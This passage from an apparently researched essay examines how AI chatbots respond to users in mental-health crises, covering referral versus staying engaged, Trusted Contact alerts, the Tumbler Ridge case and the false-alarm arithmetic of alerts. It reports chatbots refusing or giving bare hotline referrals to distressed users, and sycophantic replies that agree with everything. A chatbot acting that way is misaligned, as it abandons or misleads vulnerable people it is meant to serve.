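These models are old, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to today's chatbots. The test was also small, with ten messages. Uneven replies are still a concern, though. Two of Anthropic's late-2025 models, for instance, did noticeably worse in longer conversations than on single messages.

Some of the objections apply however new the model is. Moore and colleagues argue that good therapy rests on a relationship between people, and that a language model has no identity and nothing at stake. They also point out that therapists sometimes have to hospitalise a client, and that US therapists have a duty to warn or protect anyone a client credibly threatens. It isn't clear what a chatbot should do in the same position. The objection about relationships matters most for treatment that lasts months. In a crisis, the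 more serious problem is that a chatbot on its own cannot act outside the conversation.

Better trial results would not settle the matter unless the trials included people in crisis. Moore and colleagues knew of one randomised trial of a language model acting as a therapist. Symptoms of some common conditions fell more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list, but the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent.

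### The Illinois law

Illinois has put part of this view into law. The governor signed the law in early August 2025, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars people and companies from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can penalize each violation by up to $10,000.

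Licensed professionals may still use AI for work such as scheduling, billing and keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or take part in "therapeutic communication" with clients. The Act's definition of this term includes offering reassurance or empathy, in a clinical or professional setting, to someone in distress.

It is unclear how far the Act applies to general-purpose chatbots. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and companies do not generally sell ChatGPT or Claude as therapists. But it defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health", and a long conversation with a suicidal user might fit that description. It also exempts peer support, but only when people with lived experience provide it. The Act sets no rule for what a chatbot should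 do in a crisis and doesn't require a referral. A company unsure what the Act covers may decide it is safest for its chatbot to say as little as possible.

### From "not a therapist" to "stop"

There is stronger evidence that chatbots should not replace therapists than that they should stop talking to someone in crisis. Moore and colleagues studied only whether chatbots should replace therapists, and they accept that models might help people find a therapist or deal with health insurance. The American Psychological Association wants chatbots to interrupt harmful conversations and show crisis resources, but it says researchers still have to determine the proper role of AI in crisis care. It also recognises that some young people may have no other private outlet.

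Anyone who argues that a chatbot should refer the person and stop needs to show that further conversation would do more harm than leaving the person alone with a phone number. Moore and colleagues compared models with therapists, but for a man who has no therapist and won't ring a helpline, the relevant comparison is between talking to a model and talking to no one.

False alarms make stopping more harmful. At the hypothetical error rates used earlier for a suicide detector, about seven of every eight flags would be wrong. If the chatbot ended the conversation at every flag, it would turn away about seven people who were in no danger for every person who was at risk. Some of those seven would probably be unhappy and looking for someone to talk to.

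### The case for staying

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that a crisis is the worst time for a chatbot to withdraw. They call withdrawing "avoidant" design and suggest that companies adopt it largely to limit liability. They point out that a chatbot will discuss how to feel less sad but may answer a more desperate question with a refusal or a standard hotline message. A teenager who has just told someone about their distress for the first time may take that message as a rejection and not try again. A user may also have had a bad experience with the service the chatbot recommends.

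They propose replacing it with the model of the community helper, or gatekeeper. Suicide-prevention programmes train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to notice warning signs, calm the person and connect them to suitable support. Nobody expects a teacher to treat a suicidal pupil, but a teacher who recited a phone number and walked away would be failing the pupil. Kaveladze and colleagues list six principles from this tradition and say how a chatbot should apply each. Suppose, for example, that a university student who is failing his course writes to a chatbot after midnight that nobody would miss him.

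The principle of investigating warning signs requires the chatbot to ask the user directly about his level of risk and respond in proportion, since he may be lonely or may have a plan for tonight. Asking is also an easy way to handle false alarms, because a student who is miserable but not at risk can say so and carry on. It works less well with someone who hides his intentions, and the chatbot still has to interpret the answer correctly.

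The principle of engaging and connecting means the chatbot stays supportive before and during the referral, without encouraging the person to depend on it emotionally. These aims can conflict, because the warmth that keeps the person talking may also lead them to return to the chatbot later instead of turning to a friend.

To refer him, the chatbot explores with him which kinds of help he could realistically use. He might refuse to call a crisis line but agree to see a university counsellor, join a local peer group or contact a support line for LGBTQ+ people. He should leave the conversation knowing what to do next and feeling more hopeful and more willing to do it.

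If he is open to it, the chatbot can also offer initial support, such as helping him write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. This is the principle that supporters of the first view are most likely to resist, because it comes closest to treatment. But the two sides already differ little in practice, since the crisis banner Anthropic may show beside Claude's replies includes a tool for writing a safety plan.

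To reduce stigma, the chatbot has to talk openly about suicide and steer the user towards safety without refusing difficult subjects. It therefore has to distinguish the user's need to talk about wanting to die from a request for information that would help them do it. GPT-4o failed to do this in the reply that Moore and colleagues reported.

The last principle is to acknowledge limitations. The chatbot should be open about what it can't do and how it handles the user's data, and should tell users that trained people are a more reliable source of support. Kaveladze and colleagues admit that a sudden switch to a serious helper may be jarring if a young person's chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend, but handling a crisis in character would be no better.

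The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents, and Kaveladze and colleagues want stricter safeguards for younger children. They also say the chatbot should recommend emergency care when it's needed, even if the user objects. They don't test a chatbot built on these principles, and evidence that a trained teacher can do this work doesn't show that a language model can.

Seven of the 14 people who wrote the essay worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, during at least part of the work, and Microsoft Research supported it. Two more work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The essay discloses these ties. Microsoft could benefit from the proposal, which includes legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. But the essay also calls for independent audits and gives companies more to do in a crisis, so it doesn't only serve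 the company's interests. These ties don't weaken the argument that a bare referral can leave someone with nothing, but the practical proposals need testing by people with no stake in the result.

### What people in crisis reported

The main evidence from people who have been in this position comes from a study by Ajmani and colleagues, who collected 53 written testimonies in May and June 2025 and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They asked for written accounts partly because people are less likely to relive a crisis when writing about it than when telling a stranger about it aloud. Six of the experts were clinicians, and the rest were advocates for groups such as young people, rural communities and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The study isn't independent of the essay, because all ten people who wrote the study also signed the essay. Several of them worked for Microsoft.

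Of the 53 respondents, 70% were 35 or under, two-thirds were women, and about a third had household incomes below $30,000. Thirty-six had used ChatGPT on the occasion they described.

For 40% of respondents, the crisis began with a painful event in a relationship, such as a death, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. For 28%, an existing mental health condition had got worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Some people in the first group would normally have turned to the person who caused the trouble, including one respondent whose only support was a boyfriend.

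About a third turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. Another third feared that people would judge them. One respondent, distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends and described their area as homophobic. About a quarter did not want to burden anyone.

In the conversation, 44% used the chatbot to vent, 19% asked for advice and 11% wanted information. One respondent's heart rate had reached 200, which set off severe health anxiety, and they asked ChatGPT what was happening and when they should go to hospital. A single message like this can involve both a mental health crisis and a possible medical emergency.

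Forty-two of the 53 were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% did something that research supports as a way of coping with a crisis:

| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Called a helpline | None |

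One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that had kept them going until they could phone their therapist in the morning. Another was frustrated that it mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they eventually went to sleep. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. A chatbot that gave a helpline number and stopped would probably have done little for these respondents, though referrals may work better for other people.

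It is harder to say how much the chatbots helped. Ajmani and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the people who called a therapist or friend might have done so anyway. They collected no transcripts and asked each person to recall their most memorable conversation. People who had come to serious harm were unlikely to answer the survey. People who had tried a chatbot once and found it useless were eligible, but may have been less inclined to take part.

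Only four respondents described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. The survey therefore gives some support for staying in the conversation with people who are distressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but very little evidence about people who may be about to kill themselves, for whom a bad reply would matter most.

### Getting a person ready to accept help

Ajmani and colleagues explain their results with the three middle stages of the stages-of-change model, a psychological theory of how people change their behaviour. In contemplation, a person accepts that there is a problem but isn't ready to act. In preparation, they become more able to act, for example by finding out where to go or working out what to say. In action, they take the step, which here means getting support from another person.

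On this account, anyone who opens a chatbot in a crisis has already reached contemplation, because they are looking for some kind of help. One of the clinicians pointed out that a suicidal person may be contemplating both getting help and ending their life. Giving them a hotline number assumes they are ready to act. If they are still in contemplation, they may need to take a smaller step first.

For example, the experts suggested that a chatbot could ask whether the person has someone they could go to tomorrow, help them list people who might be supportive, or let them rehearse what they would say. One advocate had designed an online quiz for people unsure about getting tested for sexually transmitted infections. Each question taught them something about testing and brought them closer to visiting a clinic. Another expert warned that more information isn't always helpful. People with obsessive-compulsive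 disorder may ask for reassurance compulsively, and a better reply might help them tolerate not knowing.

From this, Ajmani and colleagues define a responsible response as one that better prepares the user to take a positive, evidence-based step and makes any harmful step they intend less likely. A chatbot meets only half of this definition if it calms someone down but leaves them no closer to reaching another person, or if it gives them a therapist's number but ignores their immediate danger.

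The survey's headline result looks less impressive under the same model. Ajmani and colleagues count coping skills, such as breathing exercises, as preparation. If action means human support, 38% of respondents (about 20 people) reached it, rather than 60%.

The model also depends on having time to prepare. A student who has felt low for weeks may well need three conversations before he is ready to see a counsellor, but someone planning suicide tonight can't wait that long. Ajmani and colleagues accept that gradual conversations may be unsuitable when a person needs immediate help, and say that researchers still have to work out when to use them. They also warn that a chatbot which supports people well could become a substitute for human contact. A company would need to know what happened after the chat to tell whether the chatbot had led someone to help, and collecting that information raises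 privacy problems.

### What child safety experts wanted

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly at Microsoft interviewed 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners in the United States who work with vulnerable people aged 8 to 18. The researchers had an AI agent draft 100 messages from imaginary children in trouble, based on documented kinds of harm. They chose 12 of these and collected chatbot replies through LMArena, a website that compares randomly chosen models. Each practitioner considered two or three of the situations and judged two contrasting replies to each against their own experience.

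The practitioners disliked refusals. One said that if a child who had always felt alone finally asked for support and got none, the child would learn never to ask again. But they objected at least as strongly to some replies that did engage. In one case, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. In others, chatbots advised children to talk to a parent, even though the parent might be using drugs or be the source of the danger.

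Practitioners also criticized referrals that looked correct. A girl who doesn't see her relationship as abusive is unlikely to call a service with "sexual assault" in its name. Telling children that school staff must report abuse is accurate, but one practitioner thought it would scare many of them out of talking to a teacher. Several complained that replies were too long, and one expected a child to stop reading after the first paragraph. The most important help should therefore come first, in words the child would accept as describing their situation.

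They valued replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked clarifying questions, explained a risk the child had missed and pointed to a trusted adult. They also wanted the chatbot to state its limits, but gently, because bluntly saying it was not the child's friend could make the child more anxious. However, asking questions may lead children to reveal more than they should. One practitioner suggested that, instead of asking a child's age, the chatbot give the options for each age group and let the child pick.

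They disagreed on some points. One thought that telling a particular child to speak to their mother could be very dangerous, while another approved of the same advice. Some wanted the chatbot to offer coping strategies in the moment, but one thought none of these conversations should happen in ChatGPT. Most wanted the chatbot to act as a link to human support. One said the best reply was "the most basic one", which would thank the child for sharing, show some empathy, and suggest a trusted adult and a hotline.

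Cha and colleagues chose the replies for their variety, so the study can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes. Each exchange was also a single message and reply, so the study doesn't cover what happens when a child answers the chatbot's question. The practitioners' criticisms are still useful. They thought refusing was harmful, but they did not think every engaged reply was better than a refusal. A chatbot that stays in the conversation has to be good at recognising danger, or it may do more damage than one that stops.

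### Where the two views agree

Despite their different slogans, both sides reject the chatbot as a replacement for a therapist, want it to detect a crisis and give contact details for human help, and expect it to be honest about its limits. In the Stanford policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Moore and three other researchers ask that chatbots "effectively transfer users in crises to appropriate resources". Giving users a number they never ring does not transfer them, so this demand is close to what Kaveladze and colleagues want. The American Psychological Association also calls for tested ways of escalating a crisis, beyond a list of links.

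They even agree on some of what the chatbot may do in conversation. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the APA accepts that a chatbot can help people organise their thoughts and prepare for appointments. Helping someone rehearse a call to a crisis line is similar, although the person is in far more danger at that point.

The remaining dispute is over how much the chatbot should do between detecting the danger and a human taking over. The first view is right that the chatbot should not attempt treatment, which rules out exploring a trauma, arguing someone out of a delusion over several hours or reassuring them that they are safe. The second view is better for someone who has read the referral but won't use it. If the student says he won't ring a stranger, the chatbot can ask who he would ring, help him write the first message and keep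 the crisis line's number visible. A company can test these limited tasks, and they need much less clinical skill than therapy.

In a medical emergency, the two approaches hardly conflict. A man with chest pain and an aching jaw needs to hear at once that he should call an ambulance, and a long conversation about how ready he feels would waste time he may not have. If he hesitates, the chatbot should stay and press him to call. A woman with a violent partner may need more conversation before any referral makes sense to her, especially if she doesn't yet see his behavior as abuse. But she also needs to know that he could find the chat on her phone.

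With either approach, the person in danger still has to make the call, send the message or accept the connection. If the student turns down every suggestion and closes the chat, neither a referral nor a better conversation can help him.

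## Whether a chatbot should alert another person

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, spent months telling ChatGPT how badly she was struggling. Her parents knew she was anxious and, later, that she felt depressed. But neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on her laptop.

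Cases like hers are the main argument that a company should tell someone when it detects serious danger. An alert to a chosen contact or the police can bring help even when the person in danger does nothing.

Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved Rottenberg. She had hidden her thoughts from the people most likely to receive one, and a parent who gets an alert still has to decide what to do. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a person trained in assessing suicide risk. Few parents or friends have that training, but if they know about the danger, they can stay with the person overnight, phone the therapist or drive the person to a hospital.

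### The clinician's duty to protect

Therapists in much of the United States already work under such a rule. It comes from the Tarasoff case, in which a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The campus police held him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the person or telling the police.

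This duty concerns danger to other people. A therapist may also break confidentiality when a patient is suicidal, but for a different reason, which is to protect the patient.

Like the psychologist, a reviewer at OpenAI may learn in private that someone is planning to kill, and may be one of the few people who know. OpenAI rejects the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that in a court filing that became public in December 2026, the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI had an interest in denying this duty because it was defending itself against lawsuits, but the comparison does fail in several ways.

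When a patient says something alarming, a therapist can examine him and ask what he meant, but a reviewer at a chatbot company has only the text, which may be part of a crime novel the user is writing.

The therapist has also agreed to look after the patient, and will normally have explained at the start when she would have to break confidentiality. She can keep treating him after warning someone. OpenAI usually closes the account of a user who plans violence, which ends what little contact it had with them.

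Identifying and locating the user is even harder. A therapist normally has her patient's name and address, while a chatbot company may have only an email address for an account that several people share. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised the question of which police force the company would tell, since it may not know where the user is.

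A company may know more about a user's thoughts than a clinician would. Rottenberg's therapist knew only what she chose to say in sessions, whereas the chat log covered months of her private thoughts.

These differences are good reasons not to apply the therapist's legal duty to chatbot companies, but they don't show that a company should stay silent. A hotel cleaner who finds a suicide note on a guest's desk has no clinical training and has never met the guest, yet most people would expect her to tell somebody. How far she or a company should go depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do.

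### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's alert for adults, Trusted Contact, began rolling out in May 2026 and covers only self-harm. Suppose a woman with a history of depression wants her sister to know if it gets bad again. According to OpenAI, the process works as follows.

A woman opens ChatGPT's settings and names her sister as her contact. She can have only one contact, who must be an adult. Her sister receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays inactive until she does. If her sister declines, the woman can ask someone else.

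Months later, OpenAI's automated monitoring detects that she may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, her sister gets a brief message by email, text or in the app. The message explains in general terms that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks her to check in and links to expert guidance on talking about it. It contains no details or transcript of the chat. The woman can change or remove her contact at any time, and her sister can withdraw.

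Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can get a similar alert. They can't read the conversations, but after human review, OpenAI may tell them that their child shows signs of acute distress, sharing only the information they need to keep the child safe. Some of the child safety practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues pointed out that a parent may also be the source of the danger. Linked accounts don't let the teenager choose a different adult.

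The adult version leaves the choice to the user. The American Psychological Association, which is wary of chatbots in a crisis, advised OpenAI on it. But an hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger, and the feature doesn't help anyone who hasn't set it up.

Many people may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter checked with her editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none had received a notice about the feature. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then created an account, and the app didn't mention it during setup. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

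OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers. NPR's test showed that a new user could miss the feature, but it was too small and informal to show how many users know about it.

A crisis is a poor time to introduce the contact feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. The contact also has to accept the invitation, which could take hours at two in the morning. Wilcox thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. People in Whiteside's peer support groups also wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they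 were thinking clearly.

Even with better publicity, the feature may not reach some of the people who need it most. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact. Rottenberg hid hers from everyone close to her and might well have chosen not to name one.

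The chosen contact may also be the wrong person to alert. A woman might have named her partner before he became violent and forgotten to remove him. He would then learn from an alert that she is in crisis, and perhaps that she has been confiding in a chatbot. Regular reminders to check the contact would reduce this risk, provided he couldn't see them on her phone.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

The best-known case of a company deciding not to send an alert involved violence against others. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account but had not told the police.

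OpenAI's automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats, and decided not to contact them. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name was released.

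The automated system had found the account, and some of the people who read the conversations thought the danger was serious. The company sent no alert because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for telling anyone outside the company, so better detection would not have changed the decision.

Sixteen days after the attack, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped them with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better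 detection of banned users who return.

OpenAI's published policy also became firmer. In August 2025, the company said it "may" refer imminent threats against others to the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the revision started before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI might have reported Van Rootselaar in time if it had already loosened its criteria and then rechecked old cases. The minister later said OpenAI would recheck earlier cases under the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI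 sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

A report might well have failed to prevent the killings. The police might have visited in June, found nothing they could act on and left. People also know about this case because it ended in a massacre, and nobody outside the company can say how many other users wrote similar things and hurt no one. Any reporting threshold low enough to catch Van Rootselaar would catch some of those users too.

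The case shows how little referrals can achieve with someone who ignores them. In its defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It seems likely from these numbers that one more recommendation would have made no difference, and that somebody outside the conversation needed to know.

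Alerts about violence need a different justification from alerts about suicide. A suicidal person can choose, in a calmer moment, who should be alerted. Someone planning an attack has strong reason not to choose anyone, and the potential victims have had no say, so the company has to justify breaking the user's privacy by the danger to those victims. OpenAI's policies follow this division. It reports imminent threats against others to the police whether or not the user agrees, while its alerts about adults at risk of self-harm go to a contact they have chosen. Some people are a danger both to themselves and to others, as Van Rootselaar was.

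### How often an alert would be right

False alarms matter more when each one goes to another person. Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot with the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate, the detector correctly flags 1,350 of those 1,500 people.

It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or 12%, are right. The table shows how this share changes with fewer false alarms. All the error rates are invented.

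| People not at risk whom the detector wrongly flags | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% |
| 0.015% | 1,350 | about 150 | 90% |

For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 6,700 people who are not at risk. A company usually reduces false alarms by requiring stronger signs of danger, but the detector then misses more people who are at risk. The table doesn't show this effect because it keeps the number of correct alerts the same.

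Whether 12% is good enough depends on who receives the alert. At that rate there are about 7.4 false alerts for every correct one, so alerts do more good than harm only if the average correct alert helps more than 7.4 times as much as the average false one hurts. A message to a chosen friend could plausibly meet this condition, because the friend's phone call might save a life and would only be awkward if the alert was false. But a friend who has had several false alerts may stop taking them seriously.

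A false report to the police can do far more damage. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who was only venting, frighten the family and leave a record. Many people would accept a text message to a sister when 57% of alerts are correct, but at that rate more than four in ten reports to the police would be false.

Enrolment can also make alerts more accurate. People who have been suicidal before are probably more likely to choose a contact, so the share at risk among enrolled users may be well above 0.15%. If it were 1.5%, about 58% of alerts from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. Offering the feature to everyone, as Wilcox suggests, would protect more people but lose some of this accuracy.

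The numbers are much less favourable for violence. Suppose ten users in a million are planning an attack, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. A company therefore needs much stronger evidence about each person than a flag before it contacts the police. This is the best argument for a high threshold, although OpenAI's threshold in 2025 proved too high for the case that mattered most.

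### What people think happens to their words

Even a correct alert may reveal something the user believed was private. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it.

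Participants mistakenly believed that the rules for licensed therapists, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also protected what they told a chatbot. They took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable as a person would be. Kwesi and colleagues also use the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people place less value on emotional disclosures than on information such as their finances or location. People may therefore tell a chatbot about their distress in detail while withholding financial information.

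Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed another 21 US chatbot users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but they still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it was helpful and seemed to understand their situation in depth. They wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, and safer handling of their data.

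The two studies share some researchers, and both recruited through Prolific, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Both relied on self-reported behaviour, and neither was designed to test how users would react to alerts.

They still point to a serious objection. If people speak freely because they expect privacy, they may stop once they learn that a company can tell others. A suicidal man who fears an alert might delete the sentence that would have triggered it, or move to a chatbot that sends none. The company then couldn't alert anyone, and he would lose the only place where he was talking about his suicidal thoughts. How often this would happen is unknown.

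Participants believed that therapists' rules protected them, but this is only partly an argument against alerts. A therapist's confidentiality has exceptions for serious danger, so users who expect to be treated like therapy clients should expect those exceptions too. However, a therapy client normally hears about them before the first session, while a chatbot user may learn about them from the news.

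### What the public says about reporting

The Logic, a Canadian business and technology publication, surveyed its subscribers after the Tumbler Ridge attack. According to El Shennawy's *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (2026), 77% of respondents wanted the federal government to require chatbot companies to report suspected violence, 10% did not, and 13% were unsure. But fewer than 1% said they "greatly" trust big technology and social media companies to safeguard their personal information.

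These percentages describe subscribers who chose to answer, and people who pay for business news may differ from most Canadians, and even more from most chatbot users. They also answered within two months of a school shooting. The survey was about violence, so it doesn't show what people think about reporting suicidal users. Respondents might also have answered differently if the question had mentioned how many of the reports might be false. Some respondents raised this problem themselves. One was uneasy about companies deciding what counts as an imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could handle all the reports.

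By contrast, people had been furious in August 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threatening users to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. Angry online comments are even less representative than a subscriber survey, but they suggest that opinion may depend on whether people picture the victims of an attack or a stranger reading their own chats.

Canada's government has proposed a law that touches on both concerns. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would set rules for how chatbot companies handle crises in which a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). It was still a bill in October, when the government published a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable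 search and seizure among the main rights involved. That protection requires a law authorising a search to intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

### What consent, review and short notices can fix

Supporters of alerts have three main replies to the privacy objection, and Trusted Contact uses all of them. The most persuasive is that users consent in advance. If a woman names her sister as her contact while well, she has decided for herself who should know, so an alert carries out her wishes even if she would refuse it during a crisis. Her consent is real only if she understands what may trigger an alert, that a person may read her chat first, and what her sister will see.

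Human review makes alerts more accurate, but it misses some real cases and reduces privacy. Suppose reviewers look at the 11,335 flags in the first row of the table, confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. They would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 false ones, raising the share of correct alerts from 12% to 55%. But they would wrongly dismiss the flags for 135 people at risk. They would also read private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were in no danger.

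Review also takes staff. NPR reported ChatGPT's own figure of 900 million users. If 1% of them enrolled, and the detector performed as in that first row, the team would have to assess about 102,000 conversations a week, each within an hour to meet OpenAI's target. A small team could not do this, so the real detector presumably flags far fewer people.

A notice without chat details keeps the woman's exact words from her sister, which matters if she has written about their childhood or her marriage. But it still reveals the most sensitive fact, that she may be thinking of harming herself. Her sister also has to guess how urgent the situation is, and may send a casual text when she should drive over.

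None of this is easy to apply to police reports. Someone planning an attack will not consent, and officers need a name, a location and enough of the conversation to judge the threat, not just a report that violence came up. When others are in danger, the decision to alert the police therefore has to depend almost entirely on human review and a demanding standard of evidence. An independent check on past decisions would help show whether a company's threshold is sensible.

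A suicidal user who has named no contact is the hardest case for this view. Calling the police without consent could do serious harm if the detector is wrong, and might deter other people from speaking openly. The company can still offer to connect the user with a trained person from within the conversation, as several of the domestic violence survivors interviewed for AinoAid wanted. The user would have to agree, and may not want to at that moment, but they wouldn't need to have planned for the crisis months before.

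## What people at risk want, and whether referrals lead to help

Experts favour giving people in danger a helpline number or connecting them to a trained counsellor, but those people may want neither, or may not act on what they are offered.

The most direct evidence on what people at risk want comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. The researchers first collected 3.3 million posts from 33 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where people post under pseudonyms, and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They then analysed 230 posts closely and sorted what people described into eight categories, including why they turned to AI, what it did and how they felt afterwards. Three of the researchers applied these categories separately and often disagreed, so the analysis is more useful as a source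 of survey questions than as a measure of how common these experiences are.

They asked those questions of 202 US adults recruited through Prolific. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and reported a recent mental health problem. About half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves during that year, and 37% (about 75 people) had thought about killing themselves. By comparison, only four people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues described using a chatbot while actively suicidal.

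### Why people in care still choose a chatbot

Of the 202, 71% were receiving professional help through therapy, psychiatric medication or both. Their most common reason for using AI, chosen by 62.4%, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Only about three in ten said they could not afford professional help, and a similar share said they could not get it soon enough.

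Loneliness does not fully explain this. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least 22% worried about being a burden even though they had someone. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks because of this worry.

The survey probably understates how much cost and waiting times matter to the wider public, because it listed four reasons to do with other people and only two to do with access, and most participants already had care. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude more cautiously that AI may fill a "disclosure gap" as well as an access gap. People who have a therapist and supportive family may still not feel able to confide in them.

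Fear of what would happen if they told a professional was an obstacle for one in five. One participant's husband has Alzheimer's disease and would have nobody to look after him if the participant went into hospital. A helpline number doesn't solve that problem. Another 28% thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help.

### Honesty and warmth

Participants also rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's emotional support, on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked highest, averaging 4.46, followed by openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34. Practical guidance, respectful disagreement, noticing a crisis, and asking what kind of help the person wants came next, and emotional warmth came last at 3.99.

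People still rated warmth as very important, at 3.99. Almost all (97.5%) had used a warm chatbot, and 81.5% of those said chatbots should behave this way. They may have rated honesty higher partly because they got less of it. Nearly three-quarters had used a chatbot that agreed with everything or told them only what they wanted to hear, and 68.5% of those said chatbots should not do this. This sycophancy was also more strongly linked to bad outcomes, such as feeling more alone, than any other chatbot behaviour.

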